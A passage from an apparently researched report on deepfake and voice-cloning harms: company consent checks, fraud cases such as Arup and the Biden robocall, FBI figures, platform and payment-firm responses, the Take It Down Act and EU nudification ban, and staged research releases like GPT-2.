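| Company | Convincing political fakes, 2024 | Step to confirm consent, 2025 |
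|---|---|---|
| Descript | 34 of 40 | Record a specific consent statement |
| Resemble AI | Not in the test | Record audio live |
| ElevenLabs | 14 of 40 | Tick a box |
| PlayHT | 40 of 40 | Tick a box |
| Speechify | 40 of 40 | Tick a box |
| Lovo | Not in the test | Tick a box |
| Veed | 27 of 40 | Not in the test |
| Invideo AI | 38 of 40 | Not in the test |

The researchers easily got around Resemble AI's live recording requirement, according to NBC Miami. Descript's spoken statement was harder to fake without another cloning service. The 2024 researchers had used such a service, which explains why Descript did so badly in their test. Staniszewski's doubts about spoken checks were therefore justified, though a spoken check still took an impostor more effort than ticking a box.

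ElevenLabs did best in 2024 because it recognized certain voices. It blocked all 25 attempts to copy five British and American politicians, but none of the 15 attempts to copy three from the European Union. A blocklist can work very well for the people on it, but it doesn't protect the Consumer Reports employee or most people whose relatives might get a fraudulent call.

Descript verified consent but, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked new users only for a name and an email address, according to Thomas Claburn of The Register. ElevenLabs charged for cloning but took customers' word that they had permission. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me, voice cloning services demand stronger voice deepfake detection* gives the fee as $5 and calls it a weak barrier. A company could both verify consent and charge a fee, which would cover more cases than either safeguard alone.

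The Consumer Reports study was small. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on what companies reported about themselves and that some did not respond. A test with one employee's voice can show that a barrier is missing, but not how often customers clone voices without consent. ElevenLabs responded by pointing to its other safeguards, including the blocked voices and the spoken test, but neither of those two would have stopped someone from copying a private person's voice with the quick tool.

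Consumer Reports recommended that companies use a technical method to confirm the speaker's consent, and argued that weak safeguards might already violate consumer protection law. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA wrote for the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, made that argument against Speechify. By then Speechify charged for cloning and displayed a script for users to read, much like Descript. The complaint alleges that the script did almost nothing to establish whose voice the customer was copying, and that it was deceptive because people who saw it would assume Speechify was checking.

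## How did cloned voices and faces come to be used in fraud?

In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent $243,000 to a bank account in Hungary because he thought his boss had asked him to over the phone. This became the standard example of voice-cloning fraud, and almost everything known about it comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes.

Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, described the calls in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The caller had the slight German accent and intonation of the parent company's chief executive, and asked the British executive to pay a supplier within the hour. He called again to say that the parent company had sent a refund, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the British executive had noticed that the refund hadn't arrived and that the call came from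 an Austrian number, so he didn't pay again. The first payment had already moved on to Mexico and other places.

Kirsch believed that the criminals had used commercial software. He had tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. His test suggests that voice cloning was possible in 2019, but not that anyone used it for these calls. The police investigation ended, and Kirsch knew of no suspects. Ajder and colleagues found no concrete evidence of synthetic audio in this case or in the others reported that year.

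The fraud certainly happened, but the caller may not have used a cloned voice. A skilled mimic could have made the calls. The best-known cloning system of 2018 produced voices that only moderately resembled their targets, and this caller also had to keep up a conversation. But a phone line hides flaws in a cloned voice, and few mimics can imitate a particular German businessman well enough to fool someone who knows him.

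*From Porn to Scams, Deepfakes Are Becoming a Big Racket* (Croft, 2019) reports that Euler Hermes paid the whole claim and went public to raise awareness. The insurer also sold fraud coverage, so it stood to gain from that awareness. But Kirsch said the company had seen no other claims involving AI, which an insurer trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to disclose.

### Arup and the Hong Kong cases

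In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had doubts at first but then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million ($25.6 million), according to Fortune (2024).

The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, gives the police account without naming the firm. The fraud began with an email in the finance chief's name. Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. They ended the call with an excuse and sent further instructions by text message. By this account, apart from the prerecorded video, the scheme was an ordinary email fraud.

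Arup confirmed that "fake voices and images were used", as quoted in Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*. The police reached the same conclusion, and they had no motive to blame sophisticated technology, as Arup might have had after losing $25.6 million. The evidence is therefore much better than in the 2019 case, although the investigation was still open when the government replied.

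Hong Kong's police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. Together with the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a second reply from December 2024, they show four cases by the end of that November:

| Date | Scheme | Sum involved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Online loan applications using stolen identities and a face-swapping program | HK$200,000 |
| January 2024 | Video call to an Arup employee | About HK$200 million |
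| May 2024 | Video call to an employee of a trading company | Nearly HK$4 million |
| October 2024 | Online dating that drew victims into cryptocurrency investments | More than HK$360 million |

Police arrested nine people in the first case and 27 in the last, so they could presumably examine the suspects' equipment as well as hear from victims. The HK$360 million is the total the syndicate took, and nobody has worked out how much of that it would have taken without deepfakes.

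The legislator who prompted the June reply had cited a study that reported a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. The police recorded no cases in the first quarter of 2023 and one in the same quarter of 2024. The study may have counted failed attempts, which people often don't report to the police.

Successful cases were rare, but the losses could be very large. The South China Morning Post reported 13,097 online frauds in Hong Kong in the first five months of 2024. Two involved deepfakes, and their victims lost HK$204 million, equal to about 13 percent of Hong Kong's total online fraud losses in the same months of 2023.

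The police had also found 21 fake videos of officials or celebrities by November 2024. They had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result, though some victims may have been too embarrassed to come forward.

### The Biden robocall

The strongest evidence comes from a case of political deception that involved no theft of money. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats received calls in which a recorded voice like Joe Biden's urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls.

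The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, draws on Kramer's emails, an interview with him and payment records. Kramer wrote the script, and an acquaintance who worked as a street magician made the recording with ElevenLabs software for $150. A calling company then placed 9,581 calls, so the fake voice cost about 1.6 cents a call. The calls displayed the phone number of a local organizer who was campaigning for Biden.

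The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID. That offense does not depend on the content of a call, so he could have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put many of the calls onto the network, and Lingo settled for $1 million.

Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*). His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never named Biden. The verdict therefore settled little about voice cloning. That November a federal court ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear. He refuses to pay the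 voters or the fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

In *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024), Starks, then an FCC commissioner, blamed both the ease with which Kramer could copy the president's voice and Lingo's decision to give the calls the highest level of caller ID verification without good reason. Cloning made an existing trick more persuasive. Starks pointed out that the FCC had fined the organizers of an earlier robocall scheme $5.1 million for trying to suppress votes in 2020.

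### What the official figures count

The latest American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 the bureau's internet crime center received 22,364 complaints that it labeled "AI related", with losses of $893 million.

These figures count all complaints that refer to AI, not just those involving synthetic media. They include complaints about scammers who used a chatbot to write their messages, and presumably about fake investments in AI companies. The figures also miss cases in which the victim never suspected a clone and so had no reason to mention one. The FBI warns that many victims of investment fraud do not realize how much AI was involved.

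| Type of fraud | Complaints that refer to AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses to this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints, including other types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

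The FBI's full list of crime types adds up to only 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, so about two-fifths of the complaints are missing from the breakdown.

The closest figure for voice-cloning fraud covers "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, less than 0.6 percent of the AI-related total. Even this figure is uncertain, because a frightened parent on a bad phone line cannot easily tell a cloned voice from a human impersonator.

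AARP, an American organization for older people, presents the $893 million as "AI-driven fraud" and gives voice cloning and deepfakes as its examples. The FBI's data cannot show that synthetic media caused most of the losses, though readers could easily conclude this from AARP's description. AARP also cites the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for the $7.9 billion lost to investment scams in 2025. That total covers all investment scams, whatever tools the criminals used.

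Hong Kong's count suits the question much better because it covers only deepfakes, but four cases are too few to show a trend. The FBI's label cannot show one yet either, because the bureau did not record it in 2023 or 2024.

### Why fraud needed no investors

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as a boss or a supplier to redirect a company's payments. American victims reported losing $3 billion to it in 2025, 99 percent of it in complaints that made no reference to AI. The criminals already had a story, a list of targets and accounts to receive the money. A cloned voice or face helped only when the victim was deciding whether the request was genuine.

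Let $L$ be the sum a criminal hopes to steal, $k$ the price of the cloning software, and $\Delta$ the amount by which a clone raises the chance of success. The software is worth buying when

$$\Delta L > k$$

For the $243,000 taken from the energy firm and the $5 that ElevenLabs later charged for cloning, this gives

$$\Delta > \frac{5}{243{,}000} \approx 0.00002$$

or one extra success in 48,600 attempts. The calculation leaves out the criminal's time and the risk of arrest, which probably matter more than the fee. Still, the software costs so little that a criminal could pay for it out of pocket.

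Even at that price, many fraudsters probably gain nothing from a clone, because a plain email already works and a phone call would only give the victim a chance to ask questions. Others may use clones without anyone noticing. Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, told The Wall Street Journal in 2019 that criminals were more likely to adopt the technology if it made attacks more successful or profitable.

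Some criminal groups could have afforded to develop their own software. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, to organized enterprises in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor. But these groups had little reason to fund research into speech or faces because companies, universities and hobbyists had already paid for it. Kirsch's test product and the software that produced Biden's voice were both on sale to the public.

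This may also be why fraud seems to have come later than pornography and entertainment. A hobbyist in 2017 could spend weeks on a face swap, but a fraudster wanted something quick that would fool a suspicious person. Investors helped indirectly by funding companies to make cloning easy and convincing, though no investor had to want fraud or profit from it.

### Did the makers profit from fraud?

A rough calculation suggests that fraudsters were never an important market for the companies that made these tools. Suppose that each of the FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints involved a different criminal, and that every one of them paid ElevenLabs $22 a month for a year:

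$$22{,}364 \times 22 \times 12 \approx \$5.9 \text{ million}$$

That is less than 1 percent of the company's $700 million in annual recurring revenue. The assumption is generous, since many of the complaints involved no cloned voice, one subscription can be used against many victims, and criminals also use other companies' tools. It omits unreported crimes and victims who complained elsewhere, but even three times the amount would be under 3 percent of revenue.

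A voice-cloning company could have lost every fraudster with little effect on its income. A consent check was expensive because it drove away honest customers. Nudify sites, by contrast, made their money from abusive users.

Fraud, then, adds a great deal to the harm $H$ in the earlier inequality $bH > fR$ and almost nothing to the income $R$. That should have favored safeguards, but the companies bore only a small share $b$ of the harm. In the 2019 case, nobody established which product, if any, the callers had used, so its maker could not be made to pay for the loss. Euler Hermes covered it, and insurers recover such costs from their other customers through premiums. ElevenLabs got bad publicity from the Biden calls and closed an account.

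A few people sold fakes directly to deceivers. The magician who made the fake Biden recording earned $150, and some of the freelancers who offered cloned speech by the word in 2019 may have had dishonest buyers. Companies found a larger business in defending against fakes. Security firms were already selling software to detect fake recordings in 2019, and one of them, Pindrop, later traced the Biden recording to ElevenLabs' software.

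Regulators could more easily act against the companies that carried a fake to its audience than against the people who made it. In the Biden case, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, although it had not created the voice or written the script.

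## What did platforms, payment firms and laws change?

People who make sexual deepfakes can often stay anonymous, but they depend on identifiable companies. A seller may need a forum to find customers, a code-hosting site, rented computers, a search engine or app store that lists the product, and firms that process payments and keep a website online. Any of these companies can refuse to serve the seller. Whether a refusal shrinks the trade or only moves it depends mostly on how easily the seller can find a replacement.

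### Forums and code hosts

Reddit closed its deepfakes forum on February 7, 2018, under public pressure, and tightened its rules against involuntary pornography. The forum had more than 90,000 subscribers, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, and many of them moved to MrDeepFakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) note in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* that the new site opened only a week after the ban. By November 2023 its forum had about 611,000 accounts, nearly seven times the number of subscribers to the Reddit forum.

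Much of that growth would probably have happened without the ban, since the software improved and accounts accumulated over almost six years. But the ban also shifted control from Reddit, which could give up one forum among many thousands without missing the income, to MrDeepFakes, whose whole business was sexual deepfakes. It did make Reddit's ordinary users less likely to come across the videos by accident.

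In July 2019, copies of DeepNude appeared on GitHub soon after the program's creators withdrew it. GitHub disabled copies for breaking its rules on sexual content, but said it acted on complaints and did not search for such projects itself. By then many people had the program on their computers, and altered copies were circulating elsewhere.

GitHub left DeepFaceLab online, although the program's page sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. DeepFaceLab was harder to classify than a program that only makes fake nudes of women, because people also used it to make films and comedy. Deleting it would have inconvenienced them as well as the pornographers.

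### Computing and search

After Google banned deepfakes from its Colab computing service in May 2022, people who tried to run DeepFaceLab there saw a warning that they might lose access. The rule covered every deepfake, even one an actor had agreed to, so Google did not have to investigate consent.

Google's ban mainly affected hobbyists, since a seller with regular customers could buy a secondhand graphics card and carry on. MrDeepFakes still listed nearly 43,000 videos eighteen months later. There might have been more without the ban, but the trade did not collapse. Google lost very little revenue, because people using the free version paid nothing.

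In July 2024 Google announced that its search engine would rank explicit fakes lower when someone searched for them using a person's name. It said changes made earlier that year had reduced exposure to explicit images in such searches by more than 70 percent. This is Google's own measurement, and it covers what searchers saw, not how many fakes were made. Reduced exposure may still matter a great deal to a woman shown in a fake, because an employer who looks her up is less likely to find it.

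Lowering rankings in searches for a victim's name does less to curb nudify apps, because buyers search for what the apps do. Ten of the leading sites still received more than 10 million visits in October 2025.

### App stores and advertising

Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their stores, but they also offer many face-swapping apps that can do much the same thing. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a June 2026 working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 such apps by hand. The apps were presented as playful editing tools, but the researchers found that 109 could make sexual deepfakes. Another 16 blocked only some attempts, and the remaining 30, fewer than one in five, passed.

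In November 2026, WIRED and AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates online platforms, reported on a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains. *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026) reports that the apps offered services such as pet portraits, language lessons and fitness features, but could also generate explicit pictures and videos. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the operators advertised the apps on Meta's platforms with explicit deepfakes.

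Apple replied that the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them, and blamed the developers for what happened afterwards. It also noted that the advertisements ran on another company's platform. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026), and Google removed others. Apple could not have removed all 400, because that count includes websites and Android apps, which it does not control. The Tech Transparency Project found that apps Apple and Google had removed from their stores still worked on its test phones.

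Meta had already tried to stop this kind of advertising in June 2025, when it sued a Hong Kong company to keep it from promoting nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram. The investigators were still finding explicit advertisements seventeen months later, so suing one advertiser evidently didn't deter the others.

### What the platforms earned

An app store that tolerates a nudify app also shares its income. Apple and Google normally keep 30 percent of what customers spend inside an app, or 15 percent if the developer is small. For the apps that the Tech Transparency Project counted in April 2026, which had taken in $122 million since launch, the two companies' commission would be somewhere between

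$$0.15 \times 122 \approx \$18 \text{ million} \quad \text{and} \quad 0.30 \times 122 \approx \$37 \text{ million}$$

This is a trivial sum for either company. Apple took in more than $100 billion from services in its 2025 financial year. Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* also reports that 31 of the apps were rated suitable for minors, and that the stores' search functions suggested searches that led to more nudify apps. The group asked both companies what they did with the revenue from apps that broke their rules, and neither answered.

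Commission therefore looks like a weak motive for stores to keep nudify apps, but it may be a stronger motive for them not to examine photo editors closely. On the group's much broader October count, the stores' share could be as much as $1.2 billion. A store that rejected every editor capable of undressing someone in a photo would put much of that at risk and annoy many customers who only make ordinary edits. In the inequality $bH > fR$, the share of income lost to the safeguard, $f$, is close to zero for a ban on obvious nudify apps and much larger for a strict test of every editor.

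Advertising platforms earn money earlier, when people see or click an advertisement, and they may keep it even if a store later removes the app. Meta's earnings from nudify advertisements are unknown. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had projected in internal documents that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too inclusive. According to the same documents, the staff who vetted suspicious advertisers could not take steps that would cost the company more than 0.15 percent of its revenue. Such a limit fixes the right-hand side of the inequality in advance, regardless of how large the harm is.

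### Card payments

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, wrote to payment firms urging them to cut off sellers of sexual deepfakes and of the tools for making them. They sent a similar appeal to search engines. The letters had no legal force, though the senders can sue companies under their states' laws.

The effect of the letters is hard to trace. Civitai lost more than half of its paying customers within months of losing card payments, which suggests that a payment firm's refusal can hurt a site. Nudify sites were better prepared for a refusal, since most of those that Gibson and colleagues audited already accepted cryptocurrency and fewer than half took credit cards.

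Still, such a site should lose some sales when it can no longer accept cards, because someone who would spend $16 on impulse may not bother to buy cryptocurrency first. Inconvenience to customers usually discourages companies from adding safeguards, but here it hurts the seller of the abusive product.

Payment firms also tend to write broad rules. The demand that Civitai reported covered even pictures of people who do not exist, so pressure on payment firms can affect lawful artists and sex workers as well as the intended targets.

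### The end of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which had stayed online through seven years of criticism, closed on May 5, 2025, apparently because it lost one supplier. Its operators announced that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service, that they had lost data, and that they would not reopen the site. They did not name the provider, which may have been the site's hosting company or another supplier.

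A week earlier, on April 28, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent. The president had said he would sign it. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, of Princeton University, saw a chance to test whether a new law and the loss of the best-known site would reduce the supply of sexual deepfakes elsewhere.

The researchers followed three forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was a 4chan board for adult requests. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and classified 86.1 percent as requests for sexual deepfakes. Most of these requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

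### How the comparison worked

To estimate what would have happened in the deepfake section without the law and the closure, the researchers built a synthetic control from sections of the same forum devoted to other kinds of pornography. The two events should have affected those sections much less. A simple before-and-after count would have mixed the effect of the events with that of other changes, such as summer holidays or a general rise in traffic.

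Let $Y_t$ be the number of posts in the deepfake section in week $t$, and $X_{jt}$ the number in another section $j$. A program chooses a weight $w_j$ for each of the other sections so that their weighted average follows $Y_t$ as closely as possible before April 28:

$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j X_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

The same weights then give an estimate for the weeks after April 28. The difference $Y_t - \hat{Y}_t$ is the estimated effect.

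A gap can also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected. For every section, they divided the average squared gap after April 28 by the average squared gap before it. If the deepfake section has the largest of the 27 ratios, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

| Section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly gap | Rank of the ratio | p-value |
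|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
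| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

A newly active contributor is someone who had not posted for two months. The increase of 737 posts on Website A was about half the usual weekly traffic in its deepfake section, which averaged about 1,450 posts a week over the year to September 2025.

The evidence from the other two forums is weaker. The 4chan analysis compared only ten sections, so its p-value could not have been below 0.1, however strong the effect. 4chan had also been offline from April 14 to 25, just before the period of interest. On Website B, the "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of invented people, and users may have changed how they labeled posts. The drop of 65 under "Celebrities" is nearly two-thirds as large as the rise of 103 under "AI-generated", although one post can carry both labels.

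### What the study can and cannot separate

The vote and the closure were seven days apart, and the data are weekly totals, so only a single week separates the two events in the data. The closure may also have been a result of the vote, if the unnamed provider left because it expected the law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore treat the two as one combined event. Their study cannot show whether a forum would have grown even more if it had lost MrDeepFakes as a competitor but faced no new law, or whether it would have shrunk if it had faced the law alone.

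On Website A, posts began to exceed the estimate in mid-March 2025, before either event, and the gap was obvious by mid-April. Users may have been following the bill through Congress and moving early to a site that offers no formal way to request removal. The researchers suggest another possible cause, Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many websites to assess their risk of carrying illegal content by March 16. When they moved the starting date back to that day, the average gap was 763 posts a week, close to the earlier figure of 737.

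That check shows that the increase is robust, but it also makes the events of April and May a less likely cause. If the section was already growing unusually fast, some of the later growth would have happened anyway. A better measure of the two events' effect would be how much the gap widened after April 28 compared with the weeks just before it.

Another explanation is better software. Image generators were improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posts in sections for AI-made pictures but not in the sections for other kinds of pornography used for comparison. A synthetic control built from those comparison sections cannot adjust for that trend.

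Migration from MrDeepFakes also seems too small to explain the numbers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give its total as 48,734 posts, a figure they take from Han and colleagues, who finished collecting in November 2023. Over roughly 300 weeks, this makes

$$\frac{48{,}734}{300} \approx 162 \text{ posts a week}$$

Website A alone gained more than four times as many posts. Most of the extra posts must have come from new activity or from people who had never posted on MrDeepFakes, unless that site had become far busier in the eighteen months before it closed.

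The researchers write that the passage of the act "caused" increases, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their evidence better supports the claim that activity did not fall, since every section in which they found a clear change had grown. Something similar happened after Congress passed a law against online sex advertising in 2018. Two large advertising sites closed, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research that found more advertisements and visitors on foreign sites within months.

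The closure of MrDeepFakes may still have done some good. The study counts only people who post, and the site also had a very large audience of viewers. It had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, so someone who was just curious would have found it at once, and may not have looked for a replacement after it closed.

### The Take It Down Act

The study ended before the act's main duties for websites began, so it tested whether the prospect of a law would deter people, not whether enforcement would. The president signed the act on May 19, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the ban on publishing intimate images without consent, including deepfakes, took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to prepare. The first conviction came on April 9, 2026, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty, according to the Senate Commerce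 Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). He had used AI to make and distribute intimate images, some of minors.

Since May 19, 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to report such images. They must remove a reported image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces this part of the act. It reminded 15 large companies of the deadline, including Apple, Meta, Reddit and X, and opened a website for complaints. According to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, nonprofits have the same duties, but internet and email providers do not.

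The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offered nudify tools. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per offense. Indicator estimated that the average nudify site took in about $424,000 a year, so eight maximum penalties would cost a site about as much as it takes in annually. Penalties of that size could raise $b$ in the inequality, the share of the harm that comes back to the company, from almost nothing to a great deal, if the FTC can find the owner and collect the money.

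The act punishes publishing a fake nude but not making one, which is the service nudify sites sell. A customer who makes a fake nude of a classmate and keeps it on a phone has not published it, and there may be nothing on any platform to remove. The victim also has to start the removal process, which requires knowing that the image exists and where it is. A slightly altered version may not count as an identical copy, so she may have to request removal again.

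Foreign sites are another problem. 4chan explains how to request removal, but its posts vanish within days, often before anyone could process a request. Britain's communications regulator has fined the forum under the Online Safety Act, but 4chan disputes the regulator's authority to do so. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence of takedowns on any of the three forums, although their study ended months before American platforms had to comply.

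### The European ban

The European Union regulates the tools as well as the images. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit certain systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so it is too early to look for effects.

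A company breaks the rule by offering a system in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it, without significant technical changes, and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

The rule for general systems targets companies that advertise a harmless photo editor and ignore what else it can do. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The ban does not cover a picture of someone in a bikini unless it shows intimate parts, so some of the 135 apps in the Tech Transparency Project's October count would remain legal.

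Under the regulation's introductory text, a company that offers a system intended for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. This goes further than anything the sellers had done on consent. Selling such a tool lawfully in Europe therefore now requires a consent check.

Laws against tools can also be too broad. Minnesota passed its own ban on nudification technology, and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps but thinks the Minnesota law is so broad that it violates constitutional free speech protections. To avoid this problem, the European text exempts consensual, medical and unrealistic images and requires only reasonable safeguards from general providers.

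The European fines look severe. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the maximum is whichever is lower. A nudify site with the average income in Indicator's estimate would face at most

$$0.07 \times \$424{,}000 \approx \$30{,}000$$

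A seller could treat the fine as a business expense. The fine is a much greater threat to a large company whose general-purpose image generator lacks safeguards. The ban may be more useful against a small site as a reason for the site's host and payment processor to drop it than as a threat of a fine.

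## What did researchers and open-source developers do to limit misuse?

The people who built synthetic media technology could limit misuse early by choosing what to publish, when and to whom, while platforms, payment firms and legislators mostly acted after it had spread. Several laboratories withheld code or trained models, OpenAI released one model in stages, and volunteers on a face-swapping project banned sexual content from their forums. The effect of these measures depended largely on how soon someone else released something similar.

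### How research leads to misuse

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, gave researchers a way to think about that choice. They distinguish three dangers in publishing:

- A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it stands, even with little technical skill.
- A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that someone with some skill could turn into a harmful tool.
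- An attention hazard is publicity that leads people to a harmful idea they might not have had themselves.

DeepNude was a product hazard, while the first face-swap code was closer to a data hazard until volunteers made it easier to run. The insurer Euler Hermes may have created an attention hazard in 2019 by publicizing the supposed voice-cloning fraud at the British energy firm. But keeping quiet also has a drawback, because banks and phone companies are unlikely to pay for defenses against a threat they have never heard of.

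Ovadya and Whittlestone then trace how a capability leads to regular misuse, using voice cloning as their example. Criminals first have to know about voice cloning and believe it would help them, and a scammer may also have to persuade a boss. Then they have to use it, which is easier with a finished product than if they need an engineer, and easier still if cloning fits into something they already do, such as phone scams. Weak defenses elsewhere also help, and Ovadya and Whittlestone mention how easily American callers could display a false number. Criminals will keep using the technology only if it pays and they can tell that it does.

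The 2024 Biden robocalls followed this path closely, combining a commercial voice clone with an existing calling service and a false caller ID number.

The paper is best known for the access ratchet, the idea that access to a technology can rarely be narrowed once it has widened. Misuse is much harder to stop once it has become easy and profitable. A lack of misuse so far is weak evidence that a method is safe, since abusing it might require years of further engineering or just a simple app.

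Ovadya and Whittlestone also list reasons why withholding research may fail. The most serious is the defector problem, in which most researchers agree not to publish something and whoever publishes it anyway gains an advantage. Two papers that look harmless may also be dangerous in combination, and a field may advance in steps so small that nobody can say which one went too far. Ovadya and Whittlestone want researchers to see that they have options, such as publishing a paper without the code or giving the code only to people they have vetted, but they do not recommend a single policy.

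### Face2Face

In 2016, researchers from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and Stanford University demonstrated Face2Face, which let someone at an ordinary webcam control the expressions of a person in an existing video in real time. Unlike a face swap, it kept the person's face and changed only its expression.

The Face2Face researchers did not share their code. Three years later, according to Ovadya and Whittlestone, nobody had turned the method into an easy-to-use product, which made harm "vastly less likely". Many people knew about the method, but anyone who wanted to misuse it had to rebuild it from the paper, and engineers who could do that had well-paid job offers elsewhere.

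The 2017 face-swap code came from an anonymous hobbyist and spread within months, while Face2Face, a method leading laboratories had published more than a year earlier, did not spread. Withholding the Face2Face code probably explains part of the difference, but demand may explain as much. Face2Face could not put a celebrity's face on a pornographic performer's body. Its obvious misuse was to make a politician appear to say something they hadn't, which also required a convincing voice, and voice cloning was still poor in 2016.

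The delay lasted about four years, until April 2020, when a programmer released Avatarify, a free program that let people control another person's face during video calls. Avatarify used code that a different research team had published, so the original group's caution could not prevent its release.

Caution was also compatible with business. Matthias Nießner, who co-created Face2Face, co-founded Synthesia, which Ovadya and Whittlestone cite for working only with closely vetted clients. A founder has commercial reasons to keep code private, so the decision to keep the Face2Face code private is not clear evidence of either self-interest or restraint.

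### GPT-2 in four steps

The best-documented staged release from these years is that of GPT-2, although the model writes text and so falls outside this report's definition of synthetic media. OpenAI announced it in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions wrote more coherently, so OpenAI published the smallest first.

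| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Other events that month |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI describes the full model but withholds it |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI publishes sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | Two students publish their own full-size model |
| November | 1.5 billion | OpenAI publishes a detector with the full model |

Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models under legal agreements. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's texts out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI considered the last increase small and took it as a reason to publish the full model.

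That reasoning is sensible for a single step, but if a developer compares each version only with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one that nobody approved. Ovadya and Whittlestone had warned of this "slow drip".

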